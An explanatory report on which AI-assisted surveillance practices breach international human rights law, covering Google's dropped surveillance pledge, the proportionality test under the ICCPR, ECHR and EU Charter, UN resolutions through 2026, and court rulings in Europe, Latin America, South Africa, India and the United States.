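# Which surveillance uses of AI breach international human rights norms

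## The right to privacy, the proportionality test and the phrase "internationally accepted norms"

Companies and governments use the phrase "internationally accepted norms" for the limits they accept on surveillance. Its meaning matters more now that governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to read messages, recognise faces, search databases and score people for risk. No treaty defines the phrase. The human right to privacy, which most states have accepted by treaty, comes closest to giving it a legal meaning. Under that right, a state may watch people only if it meets certain conditions, which lawyers often call the proportionality test.

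### Google's clause and its removal

A prominent use of the phrase is in Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018 after employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy, including weapons and technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google did not explain what these norms were, but they were presumably more specific than human rights law in general, because a separate entry excluded technologies whose purpose contravened "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

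Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018), published the day after the principles, pointed to the Chinese government's surveillance of its own citizens and to the allegation that Barack Obama had approved the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. It was unclear which norms Google would follow, because "norm" can mean either what states commonly do or what they have agreed they ought to do. If it means what states commonly do, the clause rules out very little, since plenty of states spy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wanted the second meaning. EFF (2018) asked Google to confirm that its norms included the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, civil society standards for communications surveillance, and "not merely the prevailing practice of many countries". EFF also conceded that nobody had settled how many principles of international law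 apply to AI.

The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 went further in *Google*, its analysis of the new principles. It complained that the commitments "lack definition" and asked Google to cite the international standards on privacy and expression by name and follow them wherever it operated. It also raised a problem that clearer definitions would not solve. Companies mostly collect data for reasons unrelated to surveillance, but police and intelligence agencies can then compel them to hand it over. A company could therefore keep its promise and build no surveillance tools, yet still supply data for surveillance.

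Google dropped the clause, along with the pledge on weapons, on 4 February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Explaining the rewrite in Google's *Responsible AI*, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies and like-minded companies should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Neither their post nor the wording that replaced the clause mentions surveillance. Google's *Our AI Principles* now commits the company to human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, which should fit the user's goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google (2026) reported that these principles continue to guide its work, and the policy tracker ConductAtlas captured the same wording on 24 September 2026.

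Human rights groups objected to the change. In its press statement *Global* (2025), Amnesty International called on Google to reverse it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) contrasted the old "clear and bold commitment" with an "almost meaningless" new one. "Clear" overstates it, given what critics said in 2018, but the Center was right about the change in structure. The old text banned a class of products, while the new one describes what the company's procedures should aim at and lists the user's goals beside human rights without ranking them. Those goals may well conflict with human rights if the user is an intelligence agency.

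Google has since accepted a different standard in its contracts. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). International human rights law requires more than permission under national law. A Google spokesperson said that the company still opposed the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight". Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that legal experts saw no enforceable limit in the contract. The experts added that US authorities can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance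 of Americans, and that current US law allows this.

### The treaty texts

The phrase "internationally accepted norms" could take its legal meaning from three main texts. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty, has the widest reach. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. An interference is unlawful if it has no basis in law, but it can be arbitrary even if a statute permits it, so "any lawful purpose" and "internationally accepted norms" are different standards.

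Article 17 does not list acceptable aims or use the word "necessary". UN resolutions have supplied what is missing, and Privacy International's *PI's Guide to International Law and Surveillance* (2021) collects several in which states recall that any interference should meet the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. These resolutions are soft law, which states norms but is not binding in the way a treaty or judgment is. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 16* (1988) extends the protection to interference by private persons and companies, and requires states to legislate against it. The Covenant therefore applies to a company such as Google indirectly, through the laws that states must pass.

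Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), from 1950, is more explicit. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Its second allows a public authority to interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose. These purposes include national security, public safety, the country's economic wellbeing, the prevention of disorder or crime, and the protection of the rights of others. Most surveillance programmes can be linked to at least one of them.

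Article 7 of the 2000 Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union closely follows the first paragraph of the Convention's Article 8, but uses "communications" in place of "correspondence". The Charter's own Article 8, which has no counterpart in the other two provisions, protects personal data as such. An organisation must process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another basis in law, and an independent authority must check compliance. Article 52(1), in the text published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, sets the conditions for limiting any Charter right. A limitation must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect other people's rights. The essence is a core of the right that no benefit can outweigh. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right,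 Article 52(3) gives both the same meaning.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who interprets it | Force of the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 17 | The states that have ratified it, more than 170 | The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts | Authoritative, but weaker than a court judgment |
| ECHR, Article 8 | The 46 member states of the Council of Europe | The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg | Binds the state that lost the case |
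| EU Charter, Articles 7, 8 and 52(1) | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg | Binds across the EU |

The condition about implementing EU law has caused much argument. In *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*, Lenaerts (2012), writing as a judge of the Luxembourg court, took it to cover a state that derogates from EU rules as well as one that carries them out. A police operation with no link to EU law stays outside the Charter, though the Convention still applies to it.

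### The test as five questions

The wording differs from text to text, but the questions that a court or committee has to answer are much the same.

1. Is there an interference? An interference is any act by a state that limits a protected right and so needs a justification. If there is none, the state has nothing to justify.
2. Is it lawful? Legality requires a public law, clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may watch them, with safeguards against arbitrary use. European courts also speak of the "quality of law".
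3. Does it have a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose that the law accepts as a reason to limit the right?
4. Is it necessary? The measure must help to achieve its aim, and no less intrusive measure would do as well.
5. Is it proportionate? The benefit must justify the harm to rights. (Confusingly, "proportionality" is the name both of this last question and of the whole test.)

A measure that fails any question from the second onwards breaches the right, even if it passes the others. The remedy depends on which question it fails. A parliament can often fix a failure of legality by passing a better statute without changing the programme, but a disproportionate programme has to be scaled back.

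The European Court of Human Rights follows roughly this order, according to its *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which the court's registry wrote and which does not bind the judges. However, the court treats the last two questions as one, because the Convention's phrase is "necessary in a democratic society". In answering that question, it leaves national authorities some room for judgement, known as the margin of appreciation. The margin tends to be wide where a state is choosing how to protect national security and narrower where an intimate part of someone's life is at stake. At least in Europe, then, the norm sets an outer limit, within which countries are free to adopt a wide range of rules on the same technology.

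In cases about secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights considers legality and necessity together instead of one after the other, as in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). People whom a state watches in secret rarely find out, so they cannot bring the facts of their own case to a judge. The court instead examines the rules on who authorises the surveillance, how long it may last and who checks it afterwards. It treats good safeguards as evidence that the state will watch people only when it needs to. The court can therefore approve or condemn a programme without learning much about whether it works.

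### Number-plate cameras on every road

Suppose a city puts a number-plate camera on every road to find stolen cars. Each camera reads the plate of every passing car and checks it against a list of stolen vehicles. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the city has 500,000 cars, 20 of them stolen, and that each car passes ten cameras a day. The cameras then make five million readings a day, of which about 200, or one in 25,000, are of stolen cars.

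The Strasbourg court has long accepted that a systematic record of what people do in public can affect their private life. A system that stores the time and place of each plate reading creates such a record of the movements of half a million cars. The city might deny any interference because drivers on a public road show their plates to everyone, but that argument suits a police officer glancing at a passing car better than a system that stores every reading. Lawyers disagree about whether a camera interferes with a driver's private life if it deletes every non-matching plate, including hers, within a second.

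To meet the legality requirement, the city needs a published law that specifies which vehicles may go on the list, how long readings may be kept, who may search them and who supervises those searches. An internal police circular would fail because drivers could not know of it. A published statute that let the police use the cameras as they saw fit would also fail, because it would not limit their discretion.

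Finding stolen cars is a legitimate aim because it counts as preventing crime. If the police later search the same number plate readings to learn who drove to a demonstration, that is a new purpose and needs its own justification.

The city needs some evidence that the cameras are necessary. If thieves swap the plates within an hour, the cameras will find few stolen cars and the measure does not help. If the cameras do find cars, the city still has to compare the measure with a milder one. If cameras on the main roads out of town would find just as many, the ones on residential streets are unnecessary.

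But suppose the full network recovers 15 more cars a week than the main-road cameras would. The city must weigh those 15 cars against the effect on everyone else. If it deletes non-matches at once, the burden on each innocent driver is slight and the city has a decent case. If it keeps everything for two years, it will hold about 3.65 billion readings, from which an official could work out who visits a clinic, a mosque or a lover. Keeping the readings does far more harm without recovering any more stolen cars. A system that wrongly matches one innocent reading in 100,000 would also produce about 50 false alerts a day alongside the 200 true ones, so one alert in five would send the police after the wrong driver.

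There is no formula for weighing recovered cars against lost privacy, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether the version that deletes readings at once is proportionate. The margin of appreciation exists for such disagreements. Keeping every reading for two years would be much harder to defend, because old readings of cars that nobody had reported stolen do little to help find cars stolen this week.

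### What AI changes

A city could run those cameras with fairly simple software. AI changes the case mainly by removing the need for human attention. Police used to need people to go through a year of stored recordings, so in practice they looked at very little. Privacy International observed that the cost of keeping data has fallen drastically while machine learning has greatly improved the means of analysing it. With automated analysis, meaning software that selects, scores or summarises people or messages before any human looks, the police can examine all five million daily readings for suspicious patterns at almost no cost per driver. The shortage of officers was never a legal safeguard, but it did limit surveillance, and without it the law has to set the limits alone.

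AI also makes it easy to link datasets that reveal little separately. Nolan said it was already technically feasible to assemble scattered data points into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. The police might, for example, join the driver's plate readings to her phone's location and her card payments. Each database may have its own statute and stated purpose, while no law covers the combination. This is a problem of legality, and it can arise even if officials obtained every item properly.

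Software can also infer things that a person never disclosed. It may infer from where a car is parked overnight that its owner is having an affair, or from regular trips to a hospital that the owner is ill. Counting the data the state collected therefore understates what the state has learned, or thinks it has learned. These inferences may be wrong, and the police may act on them anyway.

Software can also reduce an intrusion. A system that deletes non-matching number plates before anyone sees them exposes fewer people than officers writing plates down by hand would. Whether the surveillance is lawful will often depend more on the system's design, and on whether anyone outside the police can check that it deletes what it should, than on whether it is labelled "AI".

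### Targeted and bulk surveillance

Targeted surveillance is directed at a person, phone or car that the authorities already have some reason to watch. In bulk surveillance, the authorities collect data first and decide afterwards what to look at. The standard example is bulk interception, in which an agency collects large volumes of communications in transit without first naming the people it wants to watch. It then picks items out with selectors, which are search terms such as an email address or a pattern. The agency may collect the content of messages or only their metadata, meaning who contacted whom, when and from where.

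The camera network has features of both. Its list of stolen cars is a very precise set of selectors, but it collects readings from every driver in the city. Its defenders can accurately point to the search, and its critics to the collection.

The distinction matters because the five questions are easiest to apply to a suspect. A judge who receives a request to tap one phone can ask what the police know about its owner and whether they have tried anything else. At the moment of bulk collection there is no suspect, so the judge can only examine what the system gathers, how it selects and who supervises it. AI complicates this further because software that searches for patterns can flag people whom nobody suspected, so that suspicion results from the surveillance, when traditionally it had to come first.

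Each of the five questions depends on facts as well as law. Whether there is an interference may depend on what the software does with data that produces no match. Legality depends partly on whether officials follow the safeguards in practice. Showing necessity requires figures on how many stolen cars the network finds and how many a milder measure would find. To judge proportionality, a court needs to know the system's error rates and whether drivers avoid a clinic or a lawful protest because they think someone may be watching (a "chilling effect"). The government that runs the system holds much of this information, and when the programme is secret, a court may have to rule without it.

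## How far the norm is shared: UN texts and law outside Europe

People in most of Europe can challenge a secret surveillance programme before an international court, but few people elsewhere can. The UN has no court that rules on bulk collection. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, and no state has asked it whether a government may collect the communications of a whole population. The proportionality test might therefore be European rather than international. If so, a company that promised to respect "internationally accepted norms" would have promised very little to its users in Brazil, India or the United States.

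### What the UN has instead of a court

UN texts on privacy differ in legal weight. The ICCPR carries the most because it is a treaty. The Human Rights Committee's interpretations of it come next. The Committee cannot enforce them, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that they deserve "great weight". Resolutions of the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council rank lower. They are soft law, but governments negotiate them line by line, so they are good evidence of what states will accept in public. Reports carry the least weight. They come from the High Commissioner for Human Rights, who is the UN's chief human rights official, and from special rapporteurs, who are independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council. It is hard to find a binding rule on AI in these texts, because the more specific ones are less binding.

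The Committee has done the most to turn the words "arbitrary or unlawful" into a test. General Comment 16, from 1988, requires legislation to specify the precise circumstances in which officials may interfere with privacy. It also requires the responsible authority to decide case by case, which is hard to reconcile with bulk interception. General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, dates from 2020 and addresses technology more recent than wiretaps. According to the Committee, people can have a claim to privacy even at a public gathering, and face recognition that identifies individuals in a crowd may infringe it, as may searching social media to find out who took part.

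The requirement that an interference be necessary and proportionate comes largely from the Committee's decisions on individual complaints. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN human rights office, traces it to *Toonen v. Australia*, a 1994 decision about a Tasmanian law against gay sex, and to later cases about surveillance and identification. In *Van Hulst v. Netherlands* (2004), the Committee found no violation where Dutch police had tapped a man's calls with his lawyer, who was under investigation. It found a violation in *Madhewoo v. Mauritius* (2021) because the government stored citizens' fingerprints on identity cards without showing that it had protected the data properly. Neither case involved AI or bulk collection, but *Madhewoo* applied the test to biometric data outside Europe.

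The complaints procedure is optional, and the United States, China, India and the United Kingdom have not accepted it. The Committee therefore cannot hear complaints against several of the states best equipped for surveillance. It can still review the general record of any state that has ratified the Covenant. It reviewed the United States' record in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed the agency's mass surveillance programmes. The Committee called on the country to respect legality, necessity and proportionality whatever the nationality or location of the people under surveillance.

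### From Snowden to the call for a moratorium

Snowden's disclosures also led the General Assembly to take up digital privacy. Brazil and Germany, whose leaders were among the NSA's reported targets, proposed its first resolution on privacy in the digital age, 68/167, which was adopted in December 2013. An early draft expressed deep concern at human rights violations that might result from surveillance, including surveillance abroad. After the United States and its closest intelligence partners objected, the final text referred instead to the "negative impact" that surveillance "may have". A year later, in resolution 69/166, the Assembly recognised that metadata can be revealing, but said only that the relevance of necessity and proportionality needed to be examined. The Human Rights Council went further in 2017, recalling that states should respect both principles. The Assembly returned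 to privacy every two years, and by 2020 its resolution also covered AI.

Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, went much further in 2021. According to OHCHR, the test requires states to choose the least intrusive option and forbids them from impairing the essence of the right. Before adopting a new AI surveillance tool, a state should also review the tools it already has, because several modest measures can add up to a severe one. This would identify problems caused by linking databases, which a separate review of each database would miss.

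The report also concluded that a law requiring telecommunications companies to keep everyone's communications data fails the proportionality test, as does compulsory biometric identification for people on welfare if the state offers no alternative. It said governments should ban social scoring and AI that sorts people on discriminatory grounds. An AI system's prediction should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. Software meant to read emotions from faces "lacks a solid scientific basis", so it is hard to defend using it to choose whom to stop or to judge whether a suspect is lying.

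Bachelet wanted a moratorium on face recognition and other remote biometric systems in public spaces, at least until the authorities could show that their systems complied with privacy standards and had no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. The police would therefore have to test a system before using it on the public.

Some of OHCHR's reasoning rests on European law. OHCHR supports its conclusion on communications data by citing its own earlier report and *Digital Rights Ireland*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It supports limits on real-time biometrics by citing the EU's data protection authorities and the European Commission's proposal for an AI law. A government in Asia or Africa could fairly reply that it never agreed to those rules. It would find the test harder to dismiss, because the Human Rights Committee developed it under a treaty with members on every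 continent.

### What the General Assembly accepted in 2024

In its latest privacy resolution, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (79/175, 17 December 2024), the UN General Assembly recalled that states "should ensure" that any interference with privacy "is consistent with the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality". The Assembly did not define necessity and omitted the requirement to choose the least intrusive measure. "Should" is also weaker than "must", which the Assembly used elsewhere in the resolution to require a public, clear and precise legal framework for surveillance.

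The passages on AI clearly resemble the 2021 report, but the Assembly softened most of the verbs.

| Subject | OHCHR, 2021 | UN General Assembly, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States should expressly ban it | "Encourages" states to refrain from using it or to stop |
| Remote biometric surveillance in public | Moratorium until authorities show that it meets the standards | "Serious concerns" about proportionality if safeguards are missing |
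| Mass collection of communications data | Blanket retention is disproportionate | States should regularly review their practices, including mass surveillance |
| Oversight | Independent and impartial bodies | Independent bodies, which may be "judicial, administrative and/or parliamentary" |

A state could comply fully with the right-hand column and still run face recognition on every street without a judge's approval, as long as it considered its safeguards adequate. In the preamble, the Assembly condemns surveillance abroad or on a mass scale as a violation of privacy, but only where it is "unlawful or arbitrary", which leaves open whether mass surveillance is arbitrary in itself. The Assembly also asks states to bear in mind "what is reasonable" in pursuing legitimate aims, which is an easier standard to meet than the European Convention's "necessary in a democratic society".

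The resolution does, however, cover national security, where governments most often ask for exceptions. In the preamble, the Assembly stresses that security measures must also be necessary and proportionate. It also called on states not to force companies to interfere with privacy arbitrarily or unlawfully, and not to interfere with encryption except as human rights law allows. Those calls are relevant to the problem ARTICLE 19 raised about Google, whose ordinary commercial data the police can demand.

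The UN General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so no government voted against it. The list of sponsors is weaker evidence of worldwide support. When the revised draft came before the Assembly's human rights committee, 26 of its 29 sponsors were members of the Council of Europe. The others were Brazil, Chile and Honduras. No African state sponsored it, nor did the United States, China, India or Russia. European governments largely drive this series of resolutions, and other governments have so far let them pass.

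The Assembly put privacy back on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. It adopted each of its seven earlier privacy resolutions between 15 and 19 December, so in early December 2026 the 2024 resolution is probably still the latest.

### The Human Rights Council and the reports of 2026

In April 2025 the Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states, adopted stronger language on biometrics in resolution 58/23, on human rights defenders and new technologies. The International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organisation that supports such defenders, published *HRC58*, a joint civil society assessment of that session. According to *HRC58*, the Council called on states to refrain from biometric mass surveillance altogether and asked them not to use or transfer AI applications and spyware that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights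 law".

The first call has no exception for systems with good safeguards, which makes it the strongest statement on the subject by a UN body of governments. But international law has no agreed definition of "biometric mass surveillance". A police force that compares passers-by with a list of 50 wanted people and deletes every other face will say that its surveillance is targeted, while opponents will point out that the camera scans everyone. ISHR regretted that, during the negotiations, the sponsors had dropped the term "transnational repression" from a revised draft and some states had tried to weaken the text with amendments. In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council also adopted a broader resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote.

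In June 2026 the High Commissioner's office published a report on what human rights law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) summarises its recommendations. States should keep assessing their systems' effects after putting them into use, and should look for harm to groups as well as to individuals. In policing, border control, welfare and military work, they should not use AI whose risks they cannot effectively reduce. They should also remove legal barriers, such as excessive claims of trade secrecy, that prevent people from challenging a decision in court. The 2021 report had already recommended that states assess a system's effects on human rights throughout its life. The 2026 report makes this practice, known as human rights due diligence, its central idea. Governments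 hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and publishing the assessments, as the 2021 report recommended, could make more of it available to others.

UN experts take a harsher view of current practice. JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies* (2026) quotes a joint statement by several experts who called digital surveillance tools "often incompatible with international human rights obligations". They warned that governments were watching growing numbers of people without reasonable suspicion, and that this deterred dissent. "Often" refers to how states use the tools, and the experts did not say that every such tool breaches the norm.

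Ana Brian Nougrères, the special rapporteur on privacy, told the Council in March 2026 that the law has a gap. CADE's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps in global collection of* (2026) explains that existing rules usually cover an organisation that sends personal data from one country to another. When someone abroad collects the data directly from people online, there may be no sender in their country for a regulator to hold responsible. Nougrères asked states to consider a treaty on the subject. She had earlier proposed updating the UN's guidelines on computerised personal data files, which date from 1990 (Geneva International Centre for Justice). Her proposal suggests that the existing norm protects people least against collection from abroad, and the United States denies that the Covenant applies to such collection.

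### The vote on human rights defenders

States had another chance to state their position on 17 November 2026, when the General Assembly's Third Committee voted on a Norwegian draft resolution about protecting human rights defenders. The committee handles human rights, and every UN member has a seat on it. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports 167 votes in favour, 4 against and 8 abstentions. The full Assembly must then approve the draft, which it normally does in December.

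According to Pozirk's *Belarus among four countries to vote against human rights defenders' safety* (2026), the text condemns unlawful digital surveillance, including the use of spyware, and the publication of defenders' personal data to harass them. More than 100 organisations had urged governments to support it in a letter, ISHR's *Civil society call for support for the resolution on human rights defenders* (2026). They welcomed its attention to biometric surveillance and AI and its call for surveillance companies to check how their products affect defenders. They also assured governments that it created no new standards or obligations, which may have made it easier to support but also means that the 167 votes endorsed existing law without extending it.

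Argentina, Belarus, Israel and the United States voted against, while China, Russia and North Korea were among those abstaining. Surveillance was probably not the main objection for most of the four. Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026) describes a concerted US effort that autumn to weaken drafts mentioning the rights of women and girls, sexual orientation and gender identity, or the International Criminal Court. Argentina, Israel and the United States had also cast the only three votes against a UN counter-terrorism text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. The United States was by then generally keeping its distance from UN human rights bodies. On 10 November it missed its own periodic review for the second year running, which no other country had ever done, according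 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026). Belarus has a more direct reason to dislike the subject, because its government has labelled all human rights organisations "extremist groups", as Pozirk reports.

Since 1998, the Assembly had adopted its resolutions on defenders by consensus at every session except in 2015, when China and Russia asked for a vote. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Human rights defenders should be supported and protected, not attacked* records the result as 117 to 14, with 40 abstentions. Support was therefore much wider in 2026, even though the text dealt more directly with surveillance, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction from most of the world.

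### Courts in Latin America, South Africa and India

Court rulings outside Europe are better evidence than resolutions that the test is shared, because a government that loses a case has to act on the ruling. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has jurisdiction over about 20 Latin American and Caribbean states, asked in *Escher v. Brazil* (2009) whether wiretaps on rural activists were lawful, had a legitimate aim, and were suitable, necessary and proportionate. It developed the test in *CAJAR v. Colombia* (October 2023). Colombian intelligence services had spent years watching members of a human rights lawyers' collective and, in some periods, their families. The court found that Colombia had violated their rights. It required a judge's prior approval for intrusive measures such as intercepting communications, and recognised people's right to know about and control the data the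 state holds on them, including in intelligence files.

*CAJAR* is stricter about the need for a judge than anything the General Assembly has adopted. But the case concerned agents who had singled out particular lawyers because of their work, so the court did not have to decide whether a state may collect everyone's messages and search them with software.

In *amaBhungane v. Minister of Justice* (2021), a case brought by a centre for investigative journalism, South Africa's Constitutional Court declared the state's bulk interception of communications unlawful because no statute authorised it. The ruling rested on legality, so the court did not have to decide whether bulk interception can be proportionate. It also left Parliament free to authorise the practice by statute, and Parliament later passed legislation to do so.

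India's Supreme Court derived a similar test from the country's own constitution. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. Under the leading opinion, an intrusion on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate state aim and means proportionate to that aim. One judge also required procedural guarantees against abuse. A year later, a smaller bench applied proportionality to Aadhaar, an identity system that holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people. The majority upheld most of the system but stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar identification under the statute. One judge dissented and would have struck down the whole law.

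The Aadhaar ruling shows that two legal systems can share a test and still reach different results. It is hard to reconcile with the Committee's decision on Mauritius, where the fingerprints were stored only on the cards and the state lost because it had not explained its safeguards. Indian practice has also fallen short of the principle. Senior officials, not judges, approve intercepting communications, and the 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies.

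### The United States: a narrower duty and a different test

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but interprets it narrowly. Article 2(1) requires a state to protect the Covenant's rights for all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Since 1995 US governments have argued that a person must meet both conditions to be covered. On that reading, the right to privacy in Article 17 does not apply when the NSA reads the email of a German in Berlin.

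The Human Rights Committee applies the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to anyone who is either within a state's territory or subject to its jurisdiction, while the United States requires both. In a 1981 case about a Uruguayan kidnapped in Argentina by Uruguayan agents, the Committee called it "unconscionable" to let a state do abroad what it may not do at home. The US reading fits the treaty's grammar better, but the Committee's fits the purpose of a human rights treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice also held that the Covenant can apply abroad.

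Even so, the Committee's reading leaves unclear whether the Covenant covers surveillance abroad. In 2004 the Committee extended a state's duties to anyone within that state's "power or effective control". This plainly covers someone the state's agents have kidnapped, but less clearly someone whose messages an agency copies from a cable 5,000 kilometres away. The High Commissioner's office argued in 2014 that control over the communications infrastructure is enough. Otherwise a state could avoid its duties under the Covenant by watching people remotely, which is how most modern surveillance works. That is a good reason for the rule, although the United States has never accepted it.

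Inside the United States, courts apply the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". They first ask whether there was a search, which usually depends on whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If there was no search, the amendment does not apply, however large the surveillance programme. In the 1970s the Supreme Court found no such expectation in records people had given to a bank or telephone company. It narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for a week or more of someone's past phone locations.

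If there was a search, courts generally either require a warrant based on probable cause or weigh the government's interest against the intrusion. This weighing resembles proportionality, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to require the least intrusive means. In the earlier example of number-plate cameras, a European judge would ask whether the city needed the ones on residential streets, but a US judge might never reach that question because drivers show their plates to everyone. The amendment also has territorial limits. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by US agents.

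The US government has nonetheless used the language of the international test. In October 2022 President Joe Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit the interception of foreign communications to what was necessary and proportionate for an approved priority, and to consider the privacy of foreigners as well as Americans. He did so to keep commercial data flowing from the EU, whose court had struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring it. A president can revoke such an order, and Biden did not concede that the Covenant required it.

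### China and Russia

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it has no obligation to comply with Article 17. Russia is a party and accepts the complaints procedure, but it left the European Convention in September 2022. Neither government openly claims that a state may watch its people as it likes. In 2015 the two countries and four Central Asian states sent the UN a proposed code of conduct for information security. Under the code, people have the same rights online as offline, and restrictions must have a basis in law and be necessary for purposes such as national security. The code also heavily emphasized state sovereignty and left each government to judge necessity for itself.

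China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 permits cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and it requires prominent signs. This wording sets a necessity test, but no court or regulator independent of the Communist Party can apply it to the police.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian initiative, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. It requires states that join to build proportionality into the investigative powers it covers, including the interception of messages. But each state does this through its own domestic law, and human rights groups campaigned against the treaty because they expected repressive governments to write weak safeguards. China and Russia can therefore agree to proportionality without letting an outside body decide what it requires.

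### Whether the norm is customary law

A rule of customary international law exists if states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. The rule binds even states that have joined no relevant treaty. Such a rule would therefore matter for China, and perhaps for US surveillance abroad, since custom has no equivalent of Article 2(1).

The case for treating the norm as customary law starts with the more than 170 parties to the Covenant, the seven General Assembly resolutions on privacy and the courts on several continents that apply much the same test. Many states break the rule, but supporters can cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which held that a custom does not require perfect compliance. The court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule. Governments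 accused of unlawful surveillance tend to respond in this way, either denying the facts or saying that they acted under a statute to protect national security.

Sceptics answer that states' surveillance practices don't match their votes for privacy. Germany and Sweden, two of the 2024 sponsors, run bulk interception programmes. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of law, concluded in 2018 that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it may be evidence of one. The wording of these resolutions also makes them easy to support, since any government can oppose "arbitrary" surveillance while denying that its own is arbitrary.

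Support falls when states have to judge a named country. A day after the vote on defenders, the same committee voted 95 to 14, with 58 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on North Korea that addressed its digital surveillance, according to IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026). The two votes are not directly comparable, because the North Korea resolution also covered many other abuses and the United States abstained over a reference to the International Criminal Court. In 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN's assessment of Xinjiang.

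The sceptics' point about practice is stronger for bulk interception than for spying on journalists and lawyers. Governments that hack journalists' phones or watch lawyers because of their clients do it in secret and deny it when caught. No state claims a legal right to do this, and hidden breaches do little to weaken a rule. Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and others, however, authorise bulk interception in published statutes and defend it in court as lawful. Because they practise it openly and believe the law allows it, a customary ban on bulk collection as such is very unlikely to exist.

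Customary international law probably requires that surveillance have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and not be grossly out of proportion to that aim. It is less likely to require the least intrusive measure, a duty that US courts reject and the General Assembly has left out of its resolutions. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is open to countries outside Europe, but it lets its parties exclude national security activities. The detailed limits on bulk collection, and on much of what AI does with the collected data, come from treaties as particular courts interpret them. The two European courts have decided by far the most cases.

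## European rulings on bulk interception and data retention

The European Court of Human Rights allows states to collect communications in bulk if their law contains enough safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice first rejected the blanket storage of communications data but has since allowed several exceptions. Critics of both courts say that procedural safeguards have replaced real limits.

### Secret surveillance before 2021

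In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers objected to a law that let the authorities monitor post and telephone calls without telling the people concerned afterwards. According to *Mass surveillance* (2024), a factsheet by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the judges considered such powers characteristic of a police state and tolerable only where strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions. They still found no violation, because espionage and terrorism had become sophisticated enough to justify some secret monitoring. The court heard the case even though the lawyers could not show that anyone had tapped their phones, and later applicants have relied on that decision.

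*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) was closer to bulk interception. German intelligence was searching telecommunications for signs of armed attack, terrorism and other grave dangers, and a freelance journalist and a colleague who took messages for her complained. The court dismissed their case as manifestly ill-founded. It tested the German law against six minimum safeguards from its earlier wiretapping cases, under which national law must set out:

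- the offences that can justify interception
- the categories of people whose communications the state may intercept
- a time limit
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the data
- the precautions for passing the data to others
- when the authorities may or must erase the data.

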